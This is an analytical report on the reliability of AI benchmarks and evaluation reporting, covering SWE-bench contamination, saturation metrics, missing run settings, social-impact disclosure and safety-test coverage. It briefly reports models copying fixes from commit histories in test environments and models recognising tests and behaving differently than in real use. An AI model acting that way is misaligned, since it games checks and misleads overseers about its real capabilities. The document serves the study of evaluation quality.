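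Wrong answer keys can also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised a key will repeat its errors. All twelve models in Yue and Vance's study gave answers that differed from the key on 63 questions where it was wrong, so they were not simply reciting it there, though they may have memorised other questions.

### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When OpenAI questioned models about its problems, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But within eight months the best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, according to Ganhotra. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An independent audit described in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is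 even worse* classified 15% to 24% of the problems as unsolvable.

OpenAI's 30% is a share of all the public problems, so it is not comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which is not. The corresponding figure for that benchmark is at least 16.4%, so the replacement may well be worse by this measure. The top score also implies that the leading agent passed some of the broken problems, because 80.3% and 30% add up to more than 100%. It might have guessed the unstated requirements, remembered them or benefited from tests that were too vague.

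The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Methods for detecting contamination in training data would not catch this because the answers were in the test environment, so evaluators have to read the run logs.

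Both benchmarks remain hard for outsiders to repair because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still evaluates models on 484 of the 500 problems. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should be published without an audit trail, including manual review results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleaner problems. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported a score for GPT-5.5.

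### What predicts saturation

A benchmark with no faulty questions can still stop separating the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for the EvalEval Coalition to find out when this happens. They drew candidates from 61 reports released with AI models and from widely cited papers, then added other benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

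They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, as when all the top models are stuck at 30%, the benchmark has stagnated. Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish saturation from stagnation.

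The standard error in this formula is also much larger than the usual one, because Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions, n, with its square root. They did this because benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The ordinary standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, so the 2-point gap is 4.5 standard errors and S is practically zero. With √n, the formula treats the test as having 100 questions. The standard error rises to 4.4 points and S to 0.82, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated.

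When Akhtar and colleagues used the real n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. Their finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of n, while comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more trustworthy.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the properties were analysed together. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower S. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.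 Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with open-ended answers.

Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and hidden test sets, and they conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would run from 15% to 85%. Hiding the questions mainly prevents contamination, and a hidden test can still saturate because models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news in that case.

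### A review of 445 benchmarks

Auditors mostly examine famous benchmarks or questions that already look suspicious, so the error rates they find do not apply to benchmarks in general. Stanford researchers who evaluated thousands of benchmarks gave a much lower figure, saying that about 5% could have serious flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025).

Bean and colleagues also took a broad sample, but they examined how researchers design benchmarks, not whether individual answers are right. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new benchmarks that test language models. A language model helped with the first screening, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that qualified:

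| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions counted in the first figure concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept. Besides random sampling, items can be chosen systematically by picking them to cover a defined range of tasks, and more than half of the benchmarks did this for at least some items. But 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% relied on it in part.

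These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark creators:

1. Define the phenomenon and state which aspects of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure nothing else. If answers must follow a strict format, for example, test separately whether models can produce that format.
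3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and check their quality.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data. Reuse is common, as 38.2% of the benchmarks took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores.
7. Analyse the models' errors to see whether they fail for lack of the intended ability or for some other reason.
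8. Justify the choice of tasks and metrics as evidence for the claim.

They don't expect every benchmark to follow all of this advice, and ask creators to explain what they skip. Adding error bars takes little work, but agreeing on a definition of "harmlessness" may be impossible. Checking the items before release helps but isn't enough. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found the 82 faulty ones only by studying what a strong model kept getting wrong. Creators therefore need to repeat the error analysis as models improve, because a weak model's failures mostly reflect its own limits.

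## Surveys of what evaluators report about their runs

To check a published score, auditors need to know the settings of the run, such as the temperature, the output limit and the inference engine. Several groups have counted how often evaluators publish these details, and the rates they found look very low. But the percentages are easy to misread, because the surveys count different things and a blank field in a database doesn't always mean the information is unpublished.

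### Missing settings

The largest survey covers the results behind Evaluation Cards, the EvalEval Coalition's reporting tool. In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun.

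For most tests, the basic settings were only temperature and the output limit. For agents, they also included the harness, a plan of the evaluation and the limits on the run. No agent result came with the plan or the run limits, so all of them counted as incomplete.

Under this definition, a result with both settings passes even if nobody recorded the inference engine, the hardware or the random seed. The June formula would also flag results that leave the two fields blank because the test uses neither setting. Berkeley's MMLU code, for example, only compares the probabilities of four letters.

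The coalition's website has since published newer figures, in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*:

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| At least one required setting missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Output limit missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Temperature (June) or decoding settings (November) missing | 93.9% | 76% |

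The 18-point rise over five months can't be attributed to better reporting alone, because the criteria and the collection both changed. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* adds the reasoning budget, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts to the list of settings. The longer list makes it harder to pass, but the site now counts only the settings that apply to a given test, which makes it easier. As the collection grew, the number of fully documented combinations rose from 1,763 to about 29,600, and a few large, well-documented batches could account for much of that increase. One family of tests, aiXamine, contains 311 benchmarks.

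The share also varies widely between models. In June, 11 of GPT-5's 213 results (5%) had both basic settings. For Claude Opus 4.7, the example in a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, 14 of 39 scores (36%) had enough documentation to be rerun.

### Benchmark documentation

Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation on 28 fields, including its goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields.

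This figure mostly reflects how many benchmarks the coalition's software had processed. Most of the descriptive fields come from cards that a language model drafts from a benchmark's paper and online repository, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with cards were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. MMLU-Pro had 26 of the 28 fields. The other two, for a preregistration link and for whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, were blank for every benchmark.

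If the whole collection followed the same pattern, the mean would be about 38%, but the median would stay near 11% because two thirds of the benchmarks had no card. A benchmark without a card may still have a thorough paper, so the median is a poor measure of how well benchmark creators document their work.

### One reporter or several

In June the collection contained 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders therefore produced nearly all the safety scores that reached the collection, but this does not mean that they check nearly all of the developers' safety tests.

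The 98.2% figure covers a collection with thousands of rarely tested models and benchmarks. Popular ones are tested much more widely. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models (41%) had results from at least two organisations, and 19 organisations had reported results for GPT-5.

When several parties do report, how often do they disagree? Reuel and colleagues call scores divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a percentage scale. They give two rates, 7.2% and 51.9%:

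| Unit | Number | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs reported by several parties | about 900 | about 65 (7.2%) |
| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric | 181 | 94 (51.9%) |

A pair counts as divergent if any of its metrics diverges. But two organisations can test the same model on the same benchmark without producing comparable scores. For example, the collection files HELM's MMLU-Pro scores under "COT correct" (correct after step-by-step reasoning), so it does not compare them with scores filed under plain "accuracy". Each of the 181 groups belongs to a single pair, so at most 181 of the 900 pairs had comparable scores. The other 700 or more apparently count as not divergent because they had no scores to compare. Of the pairs with comparable scores, at least 36% diverged (65 of at most 181).

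The 51.9% is therefore the better measure of how often organisations disagree when they report the same metric for the same model. The 7.2% is the share of all multiply reported pairs that have a flagged disagreement. Neither rate predicts how often a typical published score would change if someone else repeated the test, because the 181 groups make up only 0.4% of the combinations and are not a random sample. In November the site reported a cross-party divergence of 21% for its larger collection.

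The five-point threshold also does not adjust for the number of questions in a test. On a 30-question test, a difference of two questions is 6.7 points, so chance alone can easily produce a flag. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which is too wide a range to be chance because the standard error with 500 questions is less than two points. Reuel and colleagues think different settings are the likely cause.

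Another of their examples is less convincing. Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two may have tested models of very different sizes.

Mistakes in matching names could affect all of these figures. The coalition's software has to match differently written names for the same thing. In a check of 200 names of each type, it correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, it creates a false disagreement. If it splits one benchmark in two, a pair with two reporters becomes two pairs with one reporter each, which inflates the 98.2%.

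### Rows and formats

Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, the coalition's shared repository, so the two collections are not independent sources of evidence. Batzner and colleagues analysed the repository as of 4 May 2026, when it had about 230,000 rows. The inference platform field, which records the online service that ran the model, was blank or marked "unknown" in more than 98% of rows. In another calculation, however, the same researchers reported that the field was filled in 27% of the time.

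The first figure gives every row equal weight. The second is the average of the shares of filled rows in each of 31 formats (the forms in which results arrive, such as a harness's logs or a leaderboard's table). Suppose the platform field is empty in all 99,000 rows from one format and filled in all 1,000 rows from another. The field is then filled in 1% of rows, but the average over the two formats is 50%.

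The real collection is similarly lopsided. AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, supplied 71% of the rows and Hugging Face another 12%, while some sources supplied fewer than 100 rows. Judging by the row figure, a result picked at random from the repository probably won't name the platform. The format figure is more useful for judging how commonly reporting systems record the platform at all.

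IBM Research reported in its public summary that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and disclosed the temperature less than 25% of the time. This mixes two measures, since the 2% is a share of rows and the temperature figure is an average over formats. In the Evaluation Cards data, which has one entry per combination, only 6% of entries had a temperature. IBM Research also blamed model providers for the omissions, although many of the rows came from leaderboards and papers by other people.

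Even the row figure overstates the problem, because the platform field is only for online services. Evaluators who run a model locally are supposed to name the inference engine in a separate field, so a blank platform field is correct for those runs.

### What a blank field means

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* says that a blank means "not reported", and the coalition never fills gaps with guesses. But a setting can be missing from the collection either because the evaluator never published it or because the program that imported the result did not pick it up.

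The average fill rates over the 31 formats show that the second explanation is common:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

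Developers of open models nearly always publish the number of parameters and the licence, and many put the size in the model's name. Yet these two fields are blank more often than any others in the table. Most of these blanks must be there because the importers did not collect the information, and some of the blanks for temperature probably have the same cause.

The importers' design is further evidence of this. Many of them copy a leaderboard's table of scores, along with details such as prices or running times. A leaderboard that uses the same settings for every model may state them once on another page, where such an importer would miss them. For example, Reuel and colleagues show a GPT-4o record from a HELM leaderboard with the harness version and platform both marked "unknown". Every Eval Ever also has a converter that reads HELM's complete run files, extracts the temperature and output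 limit, and tries to identify the platform.

This also makes one comparison in the Evaluation Cards data hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the developers' rows included 0.0% of the two basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the third parties'. Because both sides cover the same models and benchmarks, the difference can't be explained by developers reporting on different tests.

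The comparison does not rule out a difference in how the rows reached the collection. Third parties can submit their own log files, which usually contain the settings, while a developer's score may come from a table that someone else compiled. The importer for LLM Stats, for example, keeps scores, prices, source links and a label for who ran the test, but its description does not mention temperature or output limits. If many of the developers' rows came through it, their settings would be blank even if the developers had published them. A rate of exactly zero across 180 pairs fits this explanation well, but it would also fit developers who never publish these settings. Reading a sample of the developers' original reports would settle the question. Until then, the comparison is weak evidence that developers disclose less than third parties.

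If a setting was in fact never published, the score is harder to check but not necessarily wrong. A well-documented score can also be misleading. For example, default settings lowered the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score on Ollama, but that score would have passed the June check as long as the report gave the temperature and output limit.

The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it leaves out unpublished tests. Its percentages describe the public results that volunteers and importers have gathered, so they could be too high or too low for evaluations in general.

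### What research papers disclose

Researchers can avoid the import problem by reading the original documents. Pape and colleagues did this for inference engines, starting with more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to find 9,018 papers whose authors had run open models themselves. They then used the language model to search for engine names and links to code, and a program to check GitHub repositories for a file listing the required software. They checked random samples of the results by hand.

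| What the paper offered | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No code and no named engine | 1,437 | 16% |
| No code, but a named engine | 820 | 9% |
| A repository that was deleted or contained no code | 460 | 5% |
| A repository with code but no list of required software | 1,778 | 20% |
| A repository with code and a list of required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| A link to another kind of site, which the program did not inspect | 663 | 7% |

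Pape and colleagues conclude that authors rarely report the engine, the software they used to run the models. Their main evidence is that only 36% of the papers without code named the engine (820 of 2,257). Papers without code make up a quarter of all the papers, and Pape and colleagues give no such figure for papers with working code. If a list of required software counts as disclosure, at least 54% of all the papers disclosed something about the engine, including 180 that named it but had an empty or deleted repository.

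About 63% of accessible repositories reportedly listed their software, but that percentage includes 460 deleted or empty repositories in the denominator. Without them, it is 68%.

These lists are still a weak form of disclosure. Many omit exact versions, and they do not record an engine's default settings. A reader could often identify the engine but could not repeat the run exactly.

Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) did a smaller audit of 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about pipelines, which are systems that use a language model in several steps. They found no controls on randomness in 75% of the papers and no records of the intermediate steps in 61%. With so few papers, the 75% figure could be off by about 11 points in either direction, even if the sample was random. But it comes from the papers themselves, so it cannot be the result of a faulty import. Evaluators do often leave out settings that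 others would need, though the true share may well be lower than the 94% of combinations without a temperature in the June collection.

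## Surveys and interviews on what is left untested

Surveys of run settings cover only published tests. To find what is untested, researchers have to start from a list of possible effects and search for tests of each one. The EvalEval Coalition did this for social impacts in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources such as research papers and leaderboards, and interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models.

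They looked for seven kinds of impact. The last column of this table counts one result per model, so a paper that tests ten models adds ten:

| Impact | What it covers | Release reports that address it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | Stereotypes and demeaning associations in a model's output | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violent threats and culturally offensive material | 50% | 1,388 |
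| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups, such as speakers of one language or accent | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Energy, emissions and hardware for training and running the model | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected information | 17% | 162 |
| Financial cost | The cost of training, running and maintaining the model | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay, conditions and wellbeing of people who label data or review harmful content | 8% | 0 |

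The figure for labour is 15 of 186 reports (8.06%). The study leaves out wider effects such as inequality or loss of trust, because these depend on how people use a model.

Annotators rated how much detail each source gave about each impact. A source that did not mention the impact scored 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for X" scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation scored 2, and a result with enough detail to understand the test scored 3. For the two kinds of cost, hardware details that would let a reader estimate the cost scored 1. Two annotators gave the same score in 85% of 390 double-checked cases. First-party results averaged 0.77, and third-party results averaged 2.64.

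### Are the two averages comparable?

The two averages treat impacts that were not addressed differently. The researchers gave every release report seven scores, one for each impact, and 873 of the resulting 1,302 scores are zeros for impacts that the report did not address. They recorded third-party scores only where they had found an evaluation. A release report that described one impact in full detail and omitted the other six would therefore average 0.43, while a third-party paper that did the same would average 3.

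The study's tables allow a fairer comparison. Release reports average about 0.56 with zeros included and 1.7 without them. Using the 1.7 figure narrows the gap to the third-party average from 1.9 points to 0.9. The published average of 0.77 is higher than 0.56 because it apparently includes results that developers released later, which average a little over 2. Like the third-party results, these later results exist only where someone had something to report.

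Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers from their literature search, and such papers have to explain their methods. On financial cost, where outsiders have little information, the release reports that addressed it scored slightly higher (about 1.2) than third parties (about 1.0).

Reuel and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounts for the developer, its country and type of organisation, the year, and whether the model is open. For six of the impacts, the coefficient for first-party reporting lies between −2.22 and −4.66 on the log-odds scale, which means a developer's odds of a higher score were between a ninth and about a hundredth of an outsider's. But the regression apparently uses the same zeros, and adjusting for country or year does not remove them. The paper extends the finding to all seven impacts, although there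 were no third-party results on labour to compare with, and the estimate for labour is close to zero (95% interval −3.1 to 2.4).

The data show that developers said nothing about two thirds of the impacts when they released their models, and usually gave less detail than outsiders on the rest. The scale rates detail rather than quality, so the study can't show that third-party tests are better, although its abstract calls them "more rigorous". For example, a fully documented accuracy score on BBQ would earn a 3 for bias, even though accuracy on BBQ depends heavily on reading and reasoning skill. Developers that reported nothing may still have run tests, since companies keep some results to themselves.

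### The fall in environmental reporting

The study reports a decline over time, especially for environmental cost and bias. Combining its quarterly averages for release reports by year gives these scores:

| Year | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
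| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Most of the decline in environmental reporting had happened by the third quarter of 2023, although Reuel and colleagues date it to after that quarter. Their quarterly average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, then fell again in 2025. New companies entered the market over this period, so the averages partly reflect a different mix of developers, but some established developers also reported less. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release.

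In the third quarter of 2025, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. This could be the start of a recovery, but only 11 models came out in that quarter, and four fully detailed reports would be enough to produce that bias average. The average for environmental reporting fell again, from 0.27 to 0.18.

Other counts support the environmental finding. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 and also found that developers had become less open. It estimates that 84% of language-model use, measured in tokens, goes through models with no environmental disclosure. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, published none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. *Hugging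 Carbon* (2026) found that under 0.2% of the more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face disclose any footprint. That count gives an obscure variant the same weight as a leading model, so it is weak evidence about the large developers.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes some exceptions. Google publishes the energy use and emissions of a prompt to its Gemini apps, but not the emissions from training. Meta publishes two figures for the training emissions of each Llama release. For Llama 3.3, they are 11,390 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent based on the local electricity supply, and practically zero after counting the renewable energy Meta buys. These differ so much that a reader could not interpret a single figure without knowing how it was calculated.

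### Reasons for not reporting

The interviews produced four explanations for the gaps. Five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. The researchers found them through professional contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers were to show them the charts of reporting trends before asking about the causes. The answers are therefore best treated as hypotheses to compare with the data.

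Several interviewees said that good methods were lacking. One academic said that bias depends so much on context that "there are no evals" for it, and a company evaluator said that designing new ones was extremely time-consuming. The lack of methods may explain why few developers report on privacy, but it is a weaker explanation for bias, because outsiders produced 465 results on bias and Meta had reported its own tests before it stopped giving details. Developers also do not need a new method to state how many data workers they hired, in which countries and at what pay.

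Reputational risk fits the findings on environmental reporting better. Developers had published emissions before, so they evidently knew how to estimate them. A company employee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Publishing a weakness can also create legal risk by attracting regulators.

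A non-profit interviewee blamed a lack of research staff, which is plausible for small organisations. But non-profit and academic developers reported on environmental impact in more detail than companies did, after adjustment for the other factors in the regression. Anthropic and Mistral scored zero on environmental reporting across all their releases in the sample, though they almost certainly had enough staff to publish an electricity figure.

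The fourth explanation is that many of these tests have no commercial value. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An academic interviewee pointed out that corporate customers worry about offensive output because it can embarrass them. Sensitive content is also the impact that developers report most often. Hardly any customer asks about the working conditions of data labellers. Commercial incentives explain the ranking of the seven impacts better than difficulty does, although ten interviews can't show how common this reasoning is.

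The causes need different remedies. Research funding can help develop missing methods, and shared tools can help small teams. Neither would help when a company has the figures but prefers not to publish them.

### What only developers can report

Outsiders can test a model's answers for bias, offensive content and unequal performance, and try to extract private information from the model. If the weights are public, outsiders can also run the model on their own machines and measure how much energy it uses. They can't observe how much computing went into training, what it cost, where the data came from or who labelled it, so the public depends on the developer for this information.

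The study found no third-party results on labour. Its search covered mainly papers and leaderboards, so it would have missed press investigations and reports by labour groups. These sources can document conditions at one contractor, but only the developer has a list of all its contractors.

Even developers sometimes lack the information they need to calculate their emissions. To convert electricity use into emissions, they need to know where the data centre is, but one interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal even the postcode. A rule requiring developers to disclose emissions would therefore also have to cover their suppliers.

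### Many languages, few tasks

"Disparate performance" includes worse results in some languages, which evaluators can find only if they have tests in those languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets and together cover 219 languages. The ten languages with the most digital resources had tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task. About 160 languages with few resources typically had tests for only one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts by sentiment or topic.

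Safety tests were rare everywhere. The researchers counted about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, nearly all for languages with more resources. These tests could miss a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in a smaller language.

The paper also says that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but elsewhere it gives the number as 48 of 219, which is 22%. One of the figures must be wrong. With either figure, dozens of languages have no second dataset to check the first against.

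Translations from English make up 56% of the dataset-language combinations. Translating is a cheap way to add languages, but a translated question about US law tests little of what a user in Nairobi needs. The English original may also have been in a model's training data. If a language has only one dataset and it is translated, this contamination can leave no usable evidence about that language. Original tests written by native speakers are more common for African languages, but each usually covers few languages.

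The number of languages tested depends on the task. The three translation benchmarks in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) cover more than 1,600 languages, over seven times as many as the survey found. A rare language may therefore have a translation test, but it almost certainly lacks a test of whether models give safe medical advice in it.

### A few companies at the top

Evaluators also concentrate on certain models. OpenAI's GPT models dominate the coalition's shared repository, and five companies make nearly all of the most frequently evaluated models. Yet Batzner and colleagues report that the 25 most evaluated models account for barely a quarter of all results. The rest are spread over thousands of other models, most of which have few results.

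The social-impact study shows a similar pattern, with 242 third-party results for Google's models, 216 for Alibaba's and 184 for Anthropic's, but only one each for the European model EuroLLM and the Emirati company G42's models. Researchers have good reason to test the most widely used models, but a national model may be the main one in its own country and still receive almost no outside testing.

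### Searching benchmarks for severe risks

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act lists abilities and tendencies that could lead to severe harm. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how many benchmark questions test them. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with any of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are some of the counts:

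| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucinating (stating false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
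| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The zeros show that these six general benchmarks don't test for a loss of human control, but other evaluations might. Prandi and colleagues mostly selected benchmarks that developers often cite, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations, which are often confidential. Their own survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a test listed as SecureBio, which is not among the six.

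The large numbers are even less informative than the zeros. Gemini counted an ordinary factual question as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer would be a false statement. It also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The same number got the hallucination label, which suggests that Gemini applied a group of labels almost automatically. The check against human experts could not establish how well Gemini recognised rare topics. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and the expected number of these in a sample of 597 was about 0.05.

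Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the code's four main risks and concluded that 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these questions are about hallucination and bias. Only 642, or 0.3%, directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception, so the benchmarks barely test that risk either.

### Newer maps

More recent surveys looked at specialised safety tests and found at least one for every main risk. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assigned 19 public benchmarks to the code's four risks, including loss of control. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items, rewording each request and placing it in simulated work situations. When they counted only a model's worst result on each item, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some fall was expected, since the lowest of several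 scores cannot exceed their average. Still, a model that passes one version of a request may fail another, so a benchmark that words each request only one way covers less than its title suggests.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 40 benchmarks against ten categories of risk. Six benchmarks mainly test autonomy and control, and nine test the safety of several agents working together. The latter subject is close to collusion, which had no questions in *Bench-2-CoP*. No benchmark mainly tests robustness and reliability, although seven partly cover them.

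Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new ways to cause a known type of harm, and only two look for harms that nobody had anticipated. Adding more lists of known requests would improve the coverage figures but leave unanticipated harms untested. Another obstacle is that models increasingly recognise tests and may then behave differently than in real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. This is a particular problem for tests of whether a model evades oversight.

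### When a gap is justified

Nobody can test everything, and equal coverage would waste effort. Testing all 219 languages in the survey on each of 15 kinds of task would require 3,285 separate tests, not counting dialects or particular risks. It makes more sense to test first where harm would be severe, where many people use the model and where a test can give a meaningful answer.

Yu and colleagues show how usage can change priorities. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Applied to their data for Claude 3 Haiku, the formula gives:

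| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real conversations | Expected failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The values in the last two rows differ from those in the paper, where they were apparently swapped. In either version, the model would fail hundreds of times more often on some types of request than on others with fairly similar refusal rates.

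Frequency alone is also a poor guide, since one failure on self-harm may do more damage than many failures on sexual content. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining likelihood with severity, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. Usage figures can mislead too, because few people will use a model in a language it handles badly, and the low usage may then seem to justify not testing that language.

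A developer can defend a gap in testing more easily if it states the gap and gives a reason that others can check. Only 34% of the benchmarks in the review specify which risks they cover and which they leave out. A good statement would also give the evidence behind the decision not to test, describe any other protection, and say what change would make a test necessary.

A developer is justified in skipping an expensive study of whether a small model helps people make biological weapons if a cheap screening test shows that the model lacks basic laboratory knowledge and the developer promises to repeat the test for each new version. Keeping the test questions secret can also be justified, because they might help an attacker, but the developer can still say who ran the test and what it covered.

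Offering a chatbot in a language without testing its safety in that language is much harder to justify. If few people use the chatbot in that language, the developer might be justified in running a short test with a few native speakers instead of a full benchmark, but not in skipping testing, because it chose to serve those users. Failing to disclose training energy or data workers' pay is even harder to justify, because the developer or its suppliers already have those records and nobody else can supply them.

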